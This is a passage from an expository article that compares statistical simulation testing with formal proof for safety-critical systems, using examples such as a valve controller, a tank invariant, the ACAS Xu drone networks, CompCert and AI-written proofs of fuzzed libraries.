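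On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the crash probability per test was 1.6 in ten million in natural traffic and 3 in a thousand in the steered traffic. Estimating the natural crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million plain tests, enough for about 30 crashes. With steered traffic it took 91,000 tests, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre trips on a three-lane highway, steering reduced the number of tests by a factor of 940. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, compared with more than 20 million plain tests on each track.

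In one version of the training, the network learned from data it had generated itself, which skewed the training and gave a crash rate that was too low. Feng and colleagues could see the error because they had a reference value from plain simulation, for which they ran 234 million tests in total. A developer who adopts the method to avoid running that many tests won't have such a reference.

Speed-ups vary a great deal between problems. The earlier framework in O'Kelly and Sinha's *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* was only 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling on a highway scenario. Rarer failures leave more room for speed-up, so these factors can't be used to rank the methods. The speed-up also depends on the number of uncertain inputs. On the two-mass problem with two inputs, plain sampling would need about 3,400 times as many simulations as Kinnear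 and DiazDelaO's method to get the same spread in its estimates. With 100 inputs the factor was about 150, and with 300 it was about 70.

More recent driving tests use the same principle. *TeraSim* (2025) makes risky interactions more frequent to cut the distance a simulated car has to drive. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test in which one other vehicle at a time behaves more dangerously than usual. That vehicle's behaviour mixes natural driving with manoeuvres that an approximate model rates as dangerous. Keeping some natural driving reduces the harm if the model is wrong about which manoeuvres matter.

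In the sensor example, suppose a mixture draws half of a million runs from the world model's own distribution and half from the proposal that tampers with sensors 1 to 6. No failure can then have a weight above 2, and the 500,000 plain runs would include about five failures from sensors 7 to 11, enough to expose the mistake. But the plain runs are the only real evidence about failures that the steering doesn't reach. If none of them produces an unexpected failure, the 3/n rule limits the probability of such failures to 6 in a million, the same limit those runs would give without any steering. The thousandfold gains apply only to the kinds of failure that the proposal makes more common.

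### What convergence leaves open

If the proposal can produce every possible failure, the importance sampling estimate provably approaches the true failure probability as the number of runs grows without limit. The controller with two flaws meets this condition, but the estimate is still likely to be wrong after a million runs. The error bar doesn't reveal this, because the tester calculates it from the same runs, and a failure that never appeared can't make it wider. Katz and colleagues conclude more generally that probability estimation and stress testing give no guarantees, since they don't necessarily cover every scenario. Dalrymple and colleagues, from level 8 of their scale upwards, require a bound that holds after a finite number of runs. Such a bound needs some further fact about the system or the proposal. The limit of 2 on the weights in the mixture is one such fact, though a weak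 one.

Facts about the system's structure can help much more. If the code and the world model show that only sensors 1 to 11 affect whether a run is a failure, 2^11, or 2,048, runs cover every case. If someone can instead show that an additional fault never turns a failure into a safe run, the tester can try each of the 593,775 ways to make exactly six of the 30 sensors faulty. These runs find both flaws and rule out any other failure that needs six faults or fewer, because every smaller set of faults is part of a set of six. They don't rule out failures that need seven or more faults.

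For continuous inputs such as speeds, a limit on how fast the outcome can change plays the same role. Suppose each run returns the smallest distance between two vehicles, and this distance can't change by more than 2 metres when the initial speed changes by 1 metre per second. If a run returns 10 metres, all speeds within 5 metres per second of the tested one are safe. Enough such runs cover the whole range. A grid with 100 values per input takes 10,000 runs for two inputs, but 10^60 for 30 inputs.

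Feng and colleagues suggest using a formal analysis of the states that vehicles can reach to help identify critical moments and direct simulation towards failures. If the analysis never overlooks a state that could lead to a crash, the tester can skip the states it doesn't identify as critical without missing a failure.

Sampling can't establish any of these structural facts, because each is a claim about every case. For example, the largest change in distance seen in a million runs may be smaller than the largest possible change. Someone has to derive the limit from the code and the model's equations, and that derivation is already part of an exhaustive proof.

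## Covering every state in the model with a proof

A computer that tries a million patterns a second can go in order through all 2^30 patterns of the valve controller in about 18 minutes, and it will find the one bad pattern. After the developer fixes the flaw, a second full pass with no failures proves that the controller handles every pattern correctly. The same number of random draws wouldn't prove this, because they repeat some patterns and skip others.

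This exhaustive test is already a proof. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) count a check of every state as a proof because the tester knows that the list of states is complete. Each run is still an ordinary simulation, but the tester also knows that the program counted from the first pattern to the last without skipping any.

Enumeration only requires running the system, so it works on black boxes. It can also work on a system with continuous inputs if the developer adds a step that rounds each input to one of a fixed list of values. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that a neural network behind such a step can receive only finitely many inputs, so a developer can check them all by running the network, whatever its size or design. The result applies to the network with the rounding step, so the developer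 has to deploy that step too. Each additional input also multiplies the number of combinations to check, so enumeration is practical only for systems with few inputs.

With 100 sensors, the valve controller would have about 1.3 × 10^30 patterns, and checking them all at a million a second would take about 40 million billion years. A proof about a system this large has to cover huge numbers of cases in one step.

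### Ruling out many patterns at once

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, takes a logical formula over on/off variables and looks for values that make it true. To check the valve controller, an engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when the controller opens the valve and opening it is dangerous. Any values that make the formula true are a counterexample to the claim that the controller never opens the valve when doing so is dangerous. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the claim holds for every state in the model.

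Suppose the 100-sensor controller keeps the valve shut whenever sensor 1 or sensor 2 is on, and otherwise decides in some complicated way. Suppose also that opening the valve can only be dangerous when at least one of those two sensors is on. Three cases then cover everything:

- If sensor 1 is on, the valve stays shut. This covers half of the patterns.
- If sensor 1 is off and sensor 2 is on, the valve stays shut. This covers a quarter.
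- If both are off, opening the valve isn't dangerous. This covers the remaining quarter.

The solver doesn't need to check the other 98 sensors. On a realistic formula, it fixes one variable after another until the formula becomes true or false, then goes back and tries other values. When a combination makes the formula false, modern solvers identify which of the fixed values caused this, add a rule against combining those values, and skip every other combination that breaks the rule.

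A SAT solver can easily find some flaws that a fuzzer misses, such as one in code that compares all 30 sensors with the bad pattern at once. The comparison is part of the solver's formula, so the solver can get the bad pattern directly from it. But if the code scrambles the sensor values with a cryptographic function before comparing the result, fixing a few sensor values determines almost nothing about that result, and the solver may have to try a large share of the patterns.

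### An invariant for runs of any length

The valve controller makes a single decision per run. Many systems act again and again, and their runs have no fixed length. Proofs about such systems usually rely on an invariant, which is a property of states that meets three conditions:

- Every starting state has the property.
- No step leads from a state that has it to a state that lacks it.
- No state that has it violates the specification.

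As Kang and Kim explain, each condition concerns only one state or one step, so an engineer can check it without following any run. Together the conditions cover every run, because the starting state has the property, so the state after one step has it, so the state after two steps has it, and so on.

For example, suppose a tank overflows above 100 litres. Each second, between 0 and 5 litres flow in, and the model allows any amount in that range. An open drain removes 10 litres a second, or empties the tank if it holds less. The drain responds with a delay: if the level is 80 litres or more at the start of one second, the controller must have the drain open from the start of the next. Below 80 litres, the controller may open or close the drain. The tank starts empty with the drain closed.

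The property "the level is at most 100 litres" can't serve as the invariant because it fails the condition on steps. A tank with 98 litres and a closed drain satisfies it, but could hold 103 litres a second later. No real run reaches 98 litres with the drain closed, but the property doesn't exclude that state. A stronger property excludes it by requiring the level to be below 85 litres if the drain is closed and below 90 litres if it is open.

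- **Start:** the tank is empty and the drain is closed, so the level is below 85.
- **Drain closed, level below 80:** at most 5 litres flow in, so the next level is below 85. The property allows this whether the drain is then open or closed.
- **Drain closed, level from 80 to just under 85:** the next level is below 90, and the controller has to have the drain open by then.
- **Drain open, level below 90:** at most 5 litres flow in and 10 flow out, so the next level is below 85, which the property allows either way.
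- **No overflow:** both limits are below 100.

These few lines cover infinitely many levels, every possible sequence of inflows and runs of any length.

The proof also holds whatever the controller does below 80 litres. A neural network that nobody understands could make those decisions, as long as a simple piece of code opens the drain at 80. The developer could retrain the network and keep the same proof, whereas simulation testing would need a new set of clean runs each time.

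*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) develops this idea for systems that combine software with physical motion. It uses a logic in which a formula can state that a property holds after every possible execution of a program. The program may contain choices, values known only to lie in some range, and motion that lasts for an unspecified time. In the same logic, an engineer can prove that a changed system never reaches a state that the original couldn't reach. The original's safety proof then also applies to the changed system, and only the change needs a new argument.

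### Barriers and reachable sets

A barrier certificate serves as an invariant for continuous motion. It is a function of the state that is negative in every starting state, positive in every unsafe state, and never goes from negative to positive as the system moves. Suppose a machine is warmer than its surroundings and loses a tenth of the temperature difference per minute, while a heater adds at most 5 degrees per minute. Runs start with a difference of 50 degrees or less, and a difference of 70 degrees or more is unsafe. The function "difference minus 60" is a barrier. At a difference of 60 degrees, the machine loses 6 degrees per minute and gains at most 5, so it must be cooling, and the difference can't rise past 60. The proof doesn't require solving the equation of motion or guessing how the heater will behave.

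Finding a suitable function is usually the hard part. One approach is to train a neural network as the certificate, then have a verifier check the conditions at every state. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of this kind with nine control tasks. The verifier has to cover all of a bounded state space with only two to six dimensions. Training can produce a wrong certificate, but a sound verifier won't accept it.

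Another approach is to compute reachable sets. The tool begins with the set of all starting states and computes a set that contains every state possible after one step, then after two steps, and so on. If none of these sets contains a violation, the specification holds for that many steps. If a new set also lies within the earlier ones, later steps can't add any states, so the specification holds forever. Tools can also work backwards from the unsafe states, as Bak and Tran do.

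Exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to store, so tools often replace them with simpler shapes that contain them. This is safe, but the simpler shape may include states that can't occur. This can happen in a tiny neural network with two ReLU units, a common type of unit that returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's input x is between −1 and 1, the units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

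Each unit returns something between 0 and 1, so a tool that tracks only these ranges concludes that the output is between 0 and 2. The output never exceeds 1, because the two units are never positive together, but the ranges alone don't show this. The tool can prove it by splitting the problem at x = 0. The first unit returns 0 for negative x and the second returns 0 for positive x, so the output is at most 1 in both halves. This method is called branch and bound. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools have converged on it, using tighter bounds than simple ranges and running on graphics processors.

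### When a grid of runs becomes a proof

Enough runs can cover a continuous space once someone has derived a limit on how fast the outcome can change as the inputs change, as in the earlier example of two vehicles. Suppose that simulation has several inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The tester divides each input's range into 100 equal parts, which divides the space into cells, and runs the simulation once at the centre of each cell. Every possible case is then within 0.005 of some centre in each input.

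Each run returns the smallest distance between the vehicles. Suppose this distance changes by at most K times the largest change in any input. If K is 100 metres and no input in a cell differs from its value at the centre by more than 0.005, the distance anywhere in the cell is within 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 metres of the distance at the centre. If the distance at every centre is more than 0.5 metres, no case in the whole space is a collision. If the distance at one centre is 0.3 metres, that cell may or may not contain a collision, and the tester can divide it into smaller cells and run the simulation at their centres.

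The number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Runs with 100 parts per input | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | A hundredth of a second |
| 5 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10^20 | About 3 million years |
| 20 | 10^40 | About 3 × 10^26 years |

A cautious value for K makes this worse. If K is ten times higher than necessary, the cells must be ten times narrower, and with five inputs that means 100,000 times as many runs. For a neural network, multiplying together the most that each layer can amplify a change gives a safe value, but it is often far too high. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the true value is NP-hard for ReLU networks with three or more layers, so no known method does it quickly for every network. It also shows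 that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, simple enumeration methods are essentially the best possible in the worst case, even though their running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Adaptive tools can still do much better on a particular system, because they use small cells only where the margin is small.

### Calculating a failure probability

Some specifications allow failures as long as they are rare. Probabilistic model checking calculates the failure probability from the model, without any sampling error. Suppose a plant has a warning state. Each minute, the plant recovers with a probability of 90 per cent, stays in the warning state with 9 per cent and fails with 1 per cent. Let x be the probability that a warning ends in failure. Then

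x = 0.01 + 0.09x

so x = 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. This one equation covers warnings of every length. A larger model has one unknown for each state, equal to the average of the unknowns for the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The unknown is 1 for a failure and 0 for a state from which failure is impossible.

The method also handles nondeterminism. Suppose the figures above apply if the operator restarts a pump, but the operator may also wait. Waiting brings recovery with a probability of 50 per cent, no change with 48 per cent and failure with 2 per cent. The model gives no probability for the operator's choice, so the worst-case failure probability is the solution of

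x = the larger of 0.01 + 0.09x and 0.02 + 0.48x

The solution is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8 per cent, and an operator who always waits reaches it. No other operator can do worse, even one who switches between options or reacts to earlier events, because neither option ever leads to a higher probability.

Statistical model checking would need a rule for the operator's choices. If the rule were a coin toss each minute, the estimate would approach 2.1 per cent, a little over half of the worst case. The simplest sound formula that Budde and colleagues give requires about 1.8 million runs to get within 0.1 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence, and a hundred times as many for each further decimal place. The method they recommend needs fewer runs when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Long runs are also a problem because the simulator has to detect when a run can no longer fail, which can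 require storing as many states as the model has.

The drawback of probabilistic model checking is that it needs an unknown for every state. If the valve controller's 30 sensors kept their values from one step to the next, the model would have more than a billion states, even without a clock or a second valve. Sampling needs to store only the current run. Solvers for large models also approximate the solution in rounds. A common stopping rule can allow arbitrarily wrong answers, though researchers have since corrected this flaw in many settings.

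### One counterexample against any number of clean runs

A single counterexample shows that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires a proof when there are infinitely many inputs or no limit on the length of a run. Kang and Kim describe this difference in terms from mathematical logic. "This program has a failure" is a Σ1 statement, which one example can establish, while "this program has no failure" is a Π1 statement, a claim about every input and every number of steps.

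In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. It follows that, for most kinds of failure, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Kang and Kim apply this to automated searches for failures. If a search uses a program to propose inputs and a computable rule to decide when to give up, it will give up on infinitely many unsafe programs without finding a failure. This holds even if the inputs come from an AI model trained on every known attack. If the search missed only finitely many unsafe programs, someone could add them as a list of exceptions, and the search would then sort all programs correctly, which Turing's result rules out. A better proposer finds failures sooner, but finding none still doesn't prove that a program is safe.

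This result is about procedures that have to work for all programs, so one can still prove that a particular program is safe, as in the tank example. It also doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because their memory is finite. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2^n states, so a complete check is possible in principle. Kang and Kim reply that nobody could carry out this check on a machine with billions of bits, and that a defender's list of checked states is never complete in practice.

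Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof implies that some true safety claims have no proof in a given system of axioms. A developer with unlimited time could look for a counterexample and a proof in parallel. If the system is unsafe, the developer eventually finds a counterexample. If the system is safe and a proof exists, the developer eventually finds the proof. If the system is safe but no proof exists, the search never ends, and the developer can't tell whether it just needs more time. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should design systems so that a safety proof exists from the start, rather than look for one after the system is finished.

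Clean test runs put a bound on the probability that the next run fails, as long as that run comes from the same distribution. Kang and Kim therefore go too far when they hold that a system with a clean test record and no proof has no assurance at all about its next input, though they are right if assurance means certainty.

### The cost of verifying a neural network

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permitted input makes a ReLU network produce an unsafe output. The paper repairs flaws in an earlier proof. When the answer to an NP-complete problem is "yes", there is evidence that a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

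The evidence in this case is a list of which ReLU units are active, meaning that their input is positive. The list determines whether each unit passes its input on or returns 0, so the network becomes a set of linear equations, and a computer can quickly check whether they allow an unsafe output. But a network with 300 ReLU units has 2^300 possible lists, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one. If the number of units stays below some fixed limit, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

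The other half of the argument shows that a fast verifier could solve logical puzzles that are already known to be hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a neat version. The puzzle is a list of m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three on/off conditions to hold. Soltanalian translates it into a network with one hidden layer whose highest possible output is

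(m − u)/3

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any choice of values leaves unsatisfied. The output can reach m/3 only if some choice satisfies every clause, so a verifier that finds out whether it can get that high has solved the puzzle. Proving that a network is safe is correspondingly hard. According to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024), this is already so for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

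Soltanalian proved that no exact verifier can be fast on average for every network with random noise added to each weight and bias, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly. Under that condition, the difficulty doesn't always depend on a network having exact weights. The proof starts from puzzles in which either some choice satisfies every clause or every choice violates at least a tenth of them. This puts a wide gap between the safe and unsafe cases, so small noise almost never changes the answer. The result concerns the worst networks to which one could add noise, and Soltanalian doesn't claim that ordinary trained networks are usually hard to verify.

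Verification can be harder still for other kinds of network. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) lists results showing that it can be PSPACE-hard for networks that calculate with rounded numbers, as real hardware does. Researchers believe that problems this hard lie outside NP. For some networks that operate on graphs, no algorithm can solve the verification problem in every case.

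### Proved, refuted or undecided

Because of these limits, an attempt at a proof can succeed, refute the specification, or end undecided. The tank proof succeeds when at most 5 litres flow in per second. If the inflow can be as high as 12 litres per second, a verifier can refute the specification with a run in which the inflow stays at 12, the controller opens the drain only when it has to, and the tank overflows after 11 seconds. A tool that tries only the candidate "at most 100 litres" would end undecided even with the smaller inflow, because that candidate fails although the tank is safe.

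Competitions between tools show how common each outcome is. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on a contest with 36,402 tasks on C programs. A tool has 15 minutes of processor time to answer "true" or "false"; otherwise the task counts as unsolved. A correct proof earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32 points. CPAchecker, one of the established tools, earned 61 per cent of the available points for finding violations but only 43 per cent of those for proofs. It earned 21 per cent of the points on tasks drawn from real software such as Linux device drivers.

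In the 2025 neural network competition, the winning tool proved 1,493 specifications and refuted 1,082. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if the tool produced a counterexample that worked. One entrant, SobolBox, used sampling and local search and reported a network as safe when it found no violation. It gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with 7 for the other six tools combined.

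These results come from small systems and limited questions. No network in the competition had more than 138 million parameters, and many had fewer than a million, whereas large language models have billions. Many of the specifications also covered only a small region, such as all images that differ slightly from one photograph. Such a proof doesn't cover other photographs, so even thousands of these proofs don't show that the network behaves correctly on every input.

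An undecided result doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. The developer can allow more computing time, use tighter bounds, or change the system. For example, the network can be trained with a method that makes it easier to verify, as Kaulen and colleagues describe for one set of benchmark networks. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dividing the proof into separate obligations for each component, so that no single proof has to cover the whole system. If all of this fails, the bound from the clean runs still holds.

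## Learning from cases where both methods were applied to the same system

A fair comparison of simulation and proof uses the same system, world model and specification for both. Bak and Tran came close to this with a collision avoidance system for drones. They searched it exhaustively, using the rounding step described earlier, and also tested it with hundreds of millions of random runs.

### A collision avoidance system for drones

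The system, ACAS Xu, advises an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers worked out the advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. Engineers later compressed the table about a thousandfold into neural networks. Bak and Tran examined an early prototype of these networks.

The system has 45 networks with 300 units each. Once a second, it picks one based on its previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. The network receives the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and both speeds. It returns one of five pieces of advice: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

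A run starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart. It fails if they come within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude. The drone can fly at any speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200. Bak and Tran consider two settings. In level flight, both aircraft stay at the same altitude throughout. In the other, they start at different altitudes, and the time until they reach the same altitude counts down second by second.

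In the world model, the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the drone follows all advice exactly and immediately, and the sensors make no errors. Bak and Tran reason that the system should at least be safe under these ideal conditions.

Verification researchers had often used these networks as a test case, but most of their proofs covered a single decision. Such a proof might show that the network always commands a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network with this property can still steer the drone into a collision, because the outcome depends on a minute or more of advice and motion. Bak and Tran therefore analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together.

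### Searching backwards from a collision

Collisions take up a small part of the space of possible states, so Bak and Tran start from them and work backwards in time. Only relative positions and headings affect the advice, so they put the intruder at the centre of the map, flying east. The search then goes as follows:

1. Divide all collision states into cells. In the coarsest version, a cell covers a 500-foot square of drone positions, a range of 100 feet per second for each speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. It also fixes the last piece of advice and the setting. This gives 1,267,200 cells.
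2. For each cell, calculate every state from which that advice would have brought the aircraft into the cell one second later. The motion within one second follows linear equations, so this calculation is exact.
3. Split these earlier states along the rounding boundaries and run the networks on each rounded state. Discard the states in which the networks would have given different advice.
4. Go back another second from the states that remain, and continue until either none are left or one of them has the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

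If the search runs out of states, no run of the rounded system ends in that cell. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are far enough apart, that state is the start of a run that ends in a collision.

An empty search proves that the rounded system has no failures, because the search would have traced any failing run back to its start. Such a run would end in one of the cells, since the cells cover all collision states. One second earlier, it would have been in a state where the networks gave the advice that led to that cell, so the search would have kept that state. The same holds for every earlier second of the run.

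When the search finds a failure of the rounded system, Bak and Tran replay it on the original networks. If the original system is safe in that run, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process ends with either a safe rounded system or a real failure of the original. A safe rounded system doesn't guarantee that the original is safe.

Working backwards also took much less computing. An earlier team had verified a similar but simpler system by working forwards, with networks half as wide and both speeds fixed. Their analysis divided the space into 74 million parts and took 227 processor-hours. With the same fixed speeds, the backward search proved the rounded version of the larger system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most 2.2 processor-hours. The forward method has the advantage that it can account for sensor errors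 and slow pilots.

### What the search found

Over the full range of speeds, the search usually found a failure in under a minute, and the replays showed that the original networks failed too.

In one counterexample, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the drone flies at 114. If both kept flying straight, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. Seven seconds into the run, the system advises a right turn. It keeps the drone turning for almost a minute, through nearly 90 degrees, until the intruder is 254 feet away.

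Bak and Tran use this run to criticise the common practice of judging such systems by counting near collisions in a large set of simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Testers can find this problem in simulation, however, by repeating each failed run with the system switched off and checking whether the aircraft still collide.

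In another counterexample, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's direction relative to the drone changes from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction, but they are far apart as inputs to a neural network. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the collision, which gives an engineer a specific problem to fix.

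Many of the failures involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried to prove safety for fast drones only. They succeeded for drone speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered every allowed intruder speed and direction, required 3.7 million cells and took about 32 minutes.

The proof failed for speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second. After finer rounding, the search found a counterexample in the original system with the drone flying at 964 feet per second. The aircraft are 498.5 feet apart when they reach the same altitude, only 1.5 feet less than the specification requires.

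### The same system under random runs

Bak and Tran then ran batches of 1.5 million simulations, the number developers had used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. They kept the proof's ideal conditions and drew speeds and directions uniformly from the full operating range. They repeated the batch 100 times for each setting, for a total of 300 million runs.

| | Level flight | Changing altitude |
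|---|---|---|
| Average failures per batch of 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Failures in all 150 million runs | 1,707 | 7 |
| Fastest drone in a failure found by sampling | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest drone in a failure reported from the search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Sampling did reveal that the system was unsafe. In level flight, about one run in 88,000 failed, so any batch would almost certainly include several failures. A developer who only wanted to know whether these networks needed more work could have found out from random runs, without the backward search.

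When altitude changes, a random run fails only if it brings the aircraft close together at the moment they reach the same altitude. This happened in only 7 of the 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no failures. A developer who ran one of those batches would have used the 3/n rule to report a failure probability below 2 in a million. That bound is correct, since the observed rate over all batches is about one in 21 million, but it leaves open whether the system can fail at all. The search found a failing run that anyone can replay, which shows that it can.

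Random runs also gave a misleading picture of where the danger was. In the level-flight failures they produced, the average drone speed was 133 feet per second and the slowest intruder flew at 928 feet per second. The search found failures with much faster drones and much slower intruders. An engineer who saw only the random runs might have concluded that only slow drones with very fast intruders were at risk, and restricted the system's use accordingly.

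Both methods covered the high-speed range, with drone speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This is two elevenths of the operating range, so about 27 million of the 150 million runs in each setting fell there, and none ended in failure. By the 3/n rule, the failure probability is below about one in 9 million for uniformly drawn encounters. The proof shows that the probability is zero however encounters are distributed, but it holds only with the rounding step in place, while the simulations tested the original networks.

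The range from 950 to 1,000 feet per second shows why the stronger claim can matter. The original system can fail in this range, yet about 7 million of the runs with changing altitude fell there without a failure. On the random runs alone, the two speed ranges look equally safe.

### How far the comparison is fair

Both methods used the same networks, equations of motion, ideal conditions and definition of a collision. This is an unusually close match, but some differences remain.

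The most important limitation is that Bak and Tran compared their search only with plain random sampling, not with the steered methods that testers use for rare failures. Those methods suit this problem because the distance between the aircraft gives a score that falls steadily as a run gets closer to failure, which cross-entropy and splitting need. Lee had already used adaptive stress testing on a similar system. Steered simulation might well have found more of the failures at extreme speeds, although it couldn't have proved that none exist above 1,000 feet per second.

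Unlike the search, random runs measure how common failures are, though here only under uniform sampling, which isn't how aircraft meet in practice. The developers had evaluated the system on 1.5 million encounters drawn from statistical models of real flights, with sensor noise, and found a near-collision probability of about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran point out that nobody could tell from that figure whether the noise or the networks caused the near-collisions.

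The proof is narrower than "safe at high speed" suggests. A thousand feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner cruises, so few drones will benefit from the proof. Bak and Tran also check the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft that fly towards each other at 1,000 feet per second or more can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks, and the proof doesn't rule this out. Bak and Tran note that existing continuous-time techniques could close this gap by slightly enlarging the sets of states before each check.

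### Random tests of a verified compiler

In an older comparison, from software, researchers tested a compiler that already had a proof. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. Its errors are hard to notice because the source code looks right and only the translated program is wrong.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, their tool for generating random C programs. A tester can compile the same program with several compilers, and if the results differ, at least one compiler has made an error. In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another.

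CompCert, one of these compilers, has a machine-checked proof that the translated program does what the source code allows. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues' report that all the other compilers had bugs in the middle end, which transforms and optimises a program between reading it and producing instructions, while CompCert had none there. Csmith also found no mistranslations at all in CompCert's development version of early 2011, after about six processor-years of testing.

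All the compilers were tested with programs from the same generator, but they differ in size, age and how much they optimise, so the proof may not be the only reason for the difference in errors. The location of the errors is better evidence of the proof's effect than their number. Csmith also found mistranslations in earlier versions of CompCert, but none were in the middle end, where all the other compilers had bugs.

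Six processor-years of testing without a mistranslation also gives only a statistical bound. If each test took ten seconds, for example, there were about 19 million tests, and the 3/n rule limits the chance of a mistranslation to about 1.6 in ten million for the kind of program that Csmith generates. That bound does not apply to the different programs that programmers write, which only the proof covers.

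The result also bears on the probability of perfection, because a long and determined search for errors in a verified program adds to the track record that Bertolino and Strigini found missing. However, a single compiler is a very small sample.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

If a compiler mistranslates a program, a proof about the source code may not hold for the compiled program. Several teams in 2026 therefore proved properties of the compiled program directly. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), formal verification used to take years of expert effort, and AI models can now do it for ordinary projects.

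Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 compiled open-source libraries. All of them were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes widely used software, so the study compares proof with testing on many more systems than the ACAS Xu case.

To fuzz a library, someone writes a small program that passes a string of bytes to the library. The fuzzer runs this program on many inputs and watches for crashes. Claude's proofs start from the same small programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they show each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into their code). A fuzzer can confirm this only for the inputs it has tried. Claude proved it for every input under 64 megabytes,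 and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

OpenNET's Russian-language account, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, the proof was about 600,000 lines long, or more than 30 lines per instruction.

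While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. OpenNET reports that there were hundreds of them and that Claude prepared fixes. Some were logical errors and others were security holes, including one in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory.

A made-up example shows how a bug can survive years of fuzzing and still block a proof. Suppose a program counts the items in a file, using a counter that can hold values up to 65,535. One more item resets the counter to zero, and the program then writes to the wrong place in memory. A fuzzer that starts from small files would have to build up a file with 65,536 items. Each added item runs the same lines of code as the one before, so the fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer. Proving that every write goes to the right place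 requires showing that the counter never passes its limit. That step fails, and the failed attempt reveals that a file with 65,536 items triggers the bug.

### What the libraries can and can't show

The study's proofs use the fuzzers' own entry points and rule out the kind of failure that fuzzers look for, but the two methods are less closely matched in other respects.

Fuzzing had already removed the easy bugs when Claude started, so the count of new bugs measures what fuzzing had left and doesn't show how the two methods compare on the same bugs. The result is still evidence against treating a long clean record under fuzzing as a sign that few bugs remain.

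The tester had also changed. A capable AI model read the code closely, and Anthropic notes in its own article that AI can now easily find bugs in software. The same model might have found many of the same bugs if Anthropic had just asked it to look for them. To separate the effect of proof from the effect of the model, someone would have to ask one copy of the model to prove each library correct, ask another to find bugs with the same amount of computing, and compare the results. Until then, the bugs are weak evidence that proof finds more than a good search does.

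A completed proof, though, rules out further crashes from that entry point on inputs under 64 megabytes, as long as the program runs as the model describes.

The 123 libraries have 239 entry points, about two each. The proofs don't cover code that can't be reached from these entry points, or larger inputs. A program that never crashes may still give wrong answers. For zlib, a widely used compression program, OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the version in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for its format.

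The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a mathematical model of that processor and Linux. Fuzzers run programs on real machines, so the two methods didn't strictly share a world model. Most deployed software runs on other processors, and different compiled code requires a new proof.

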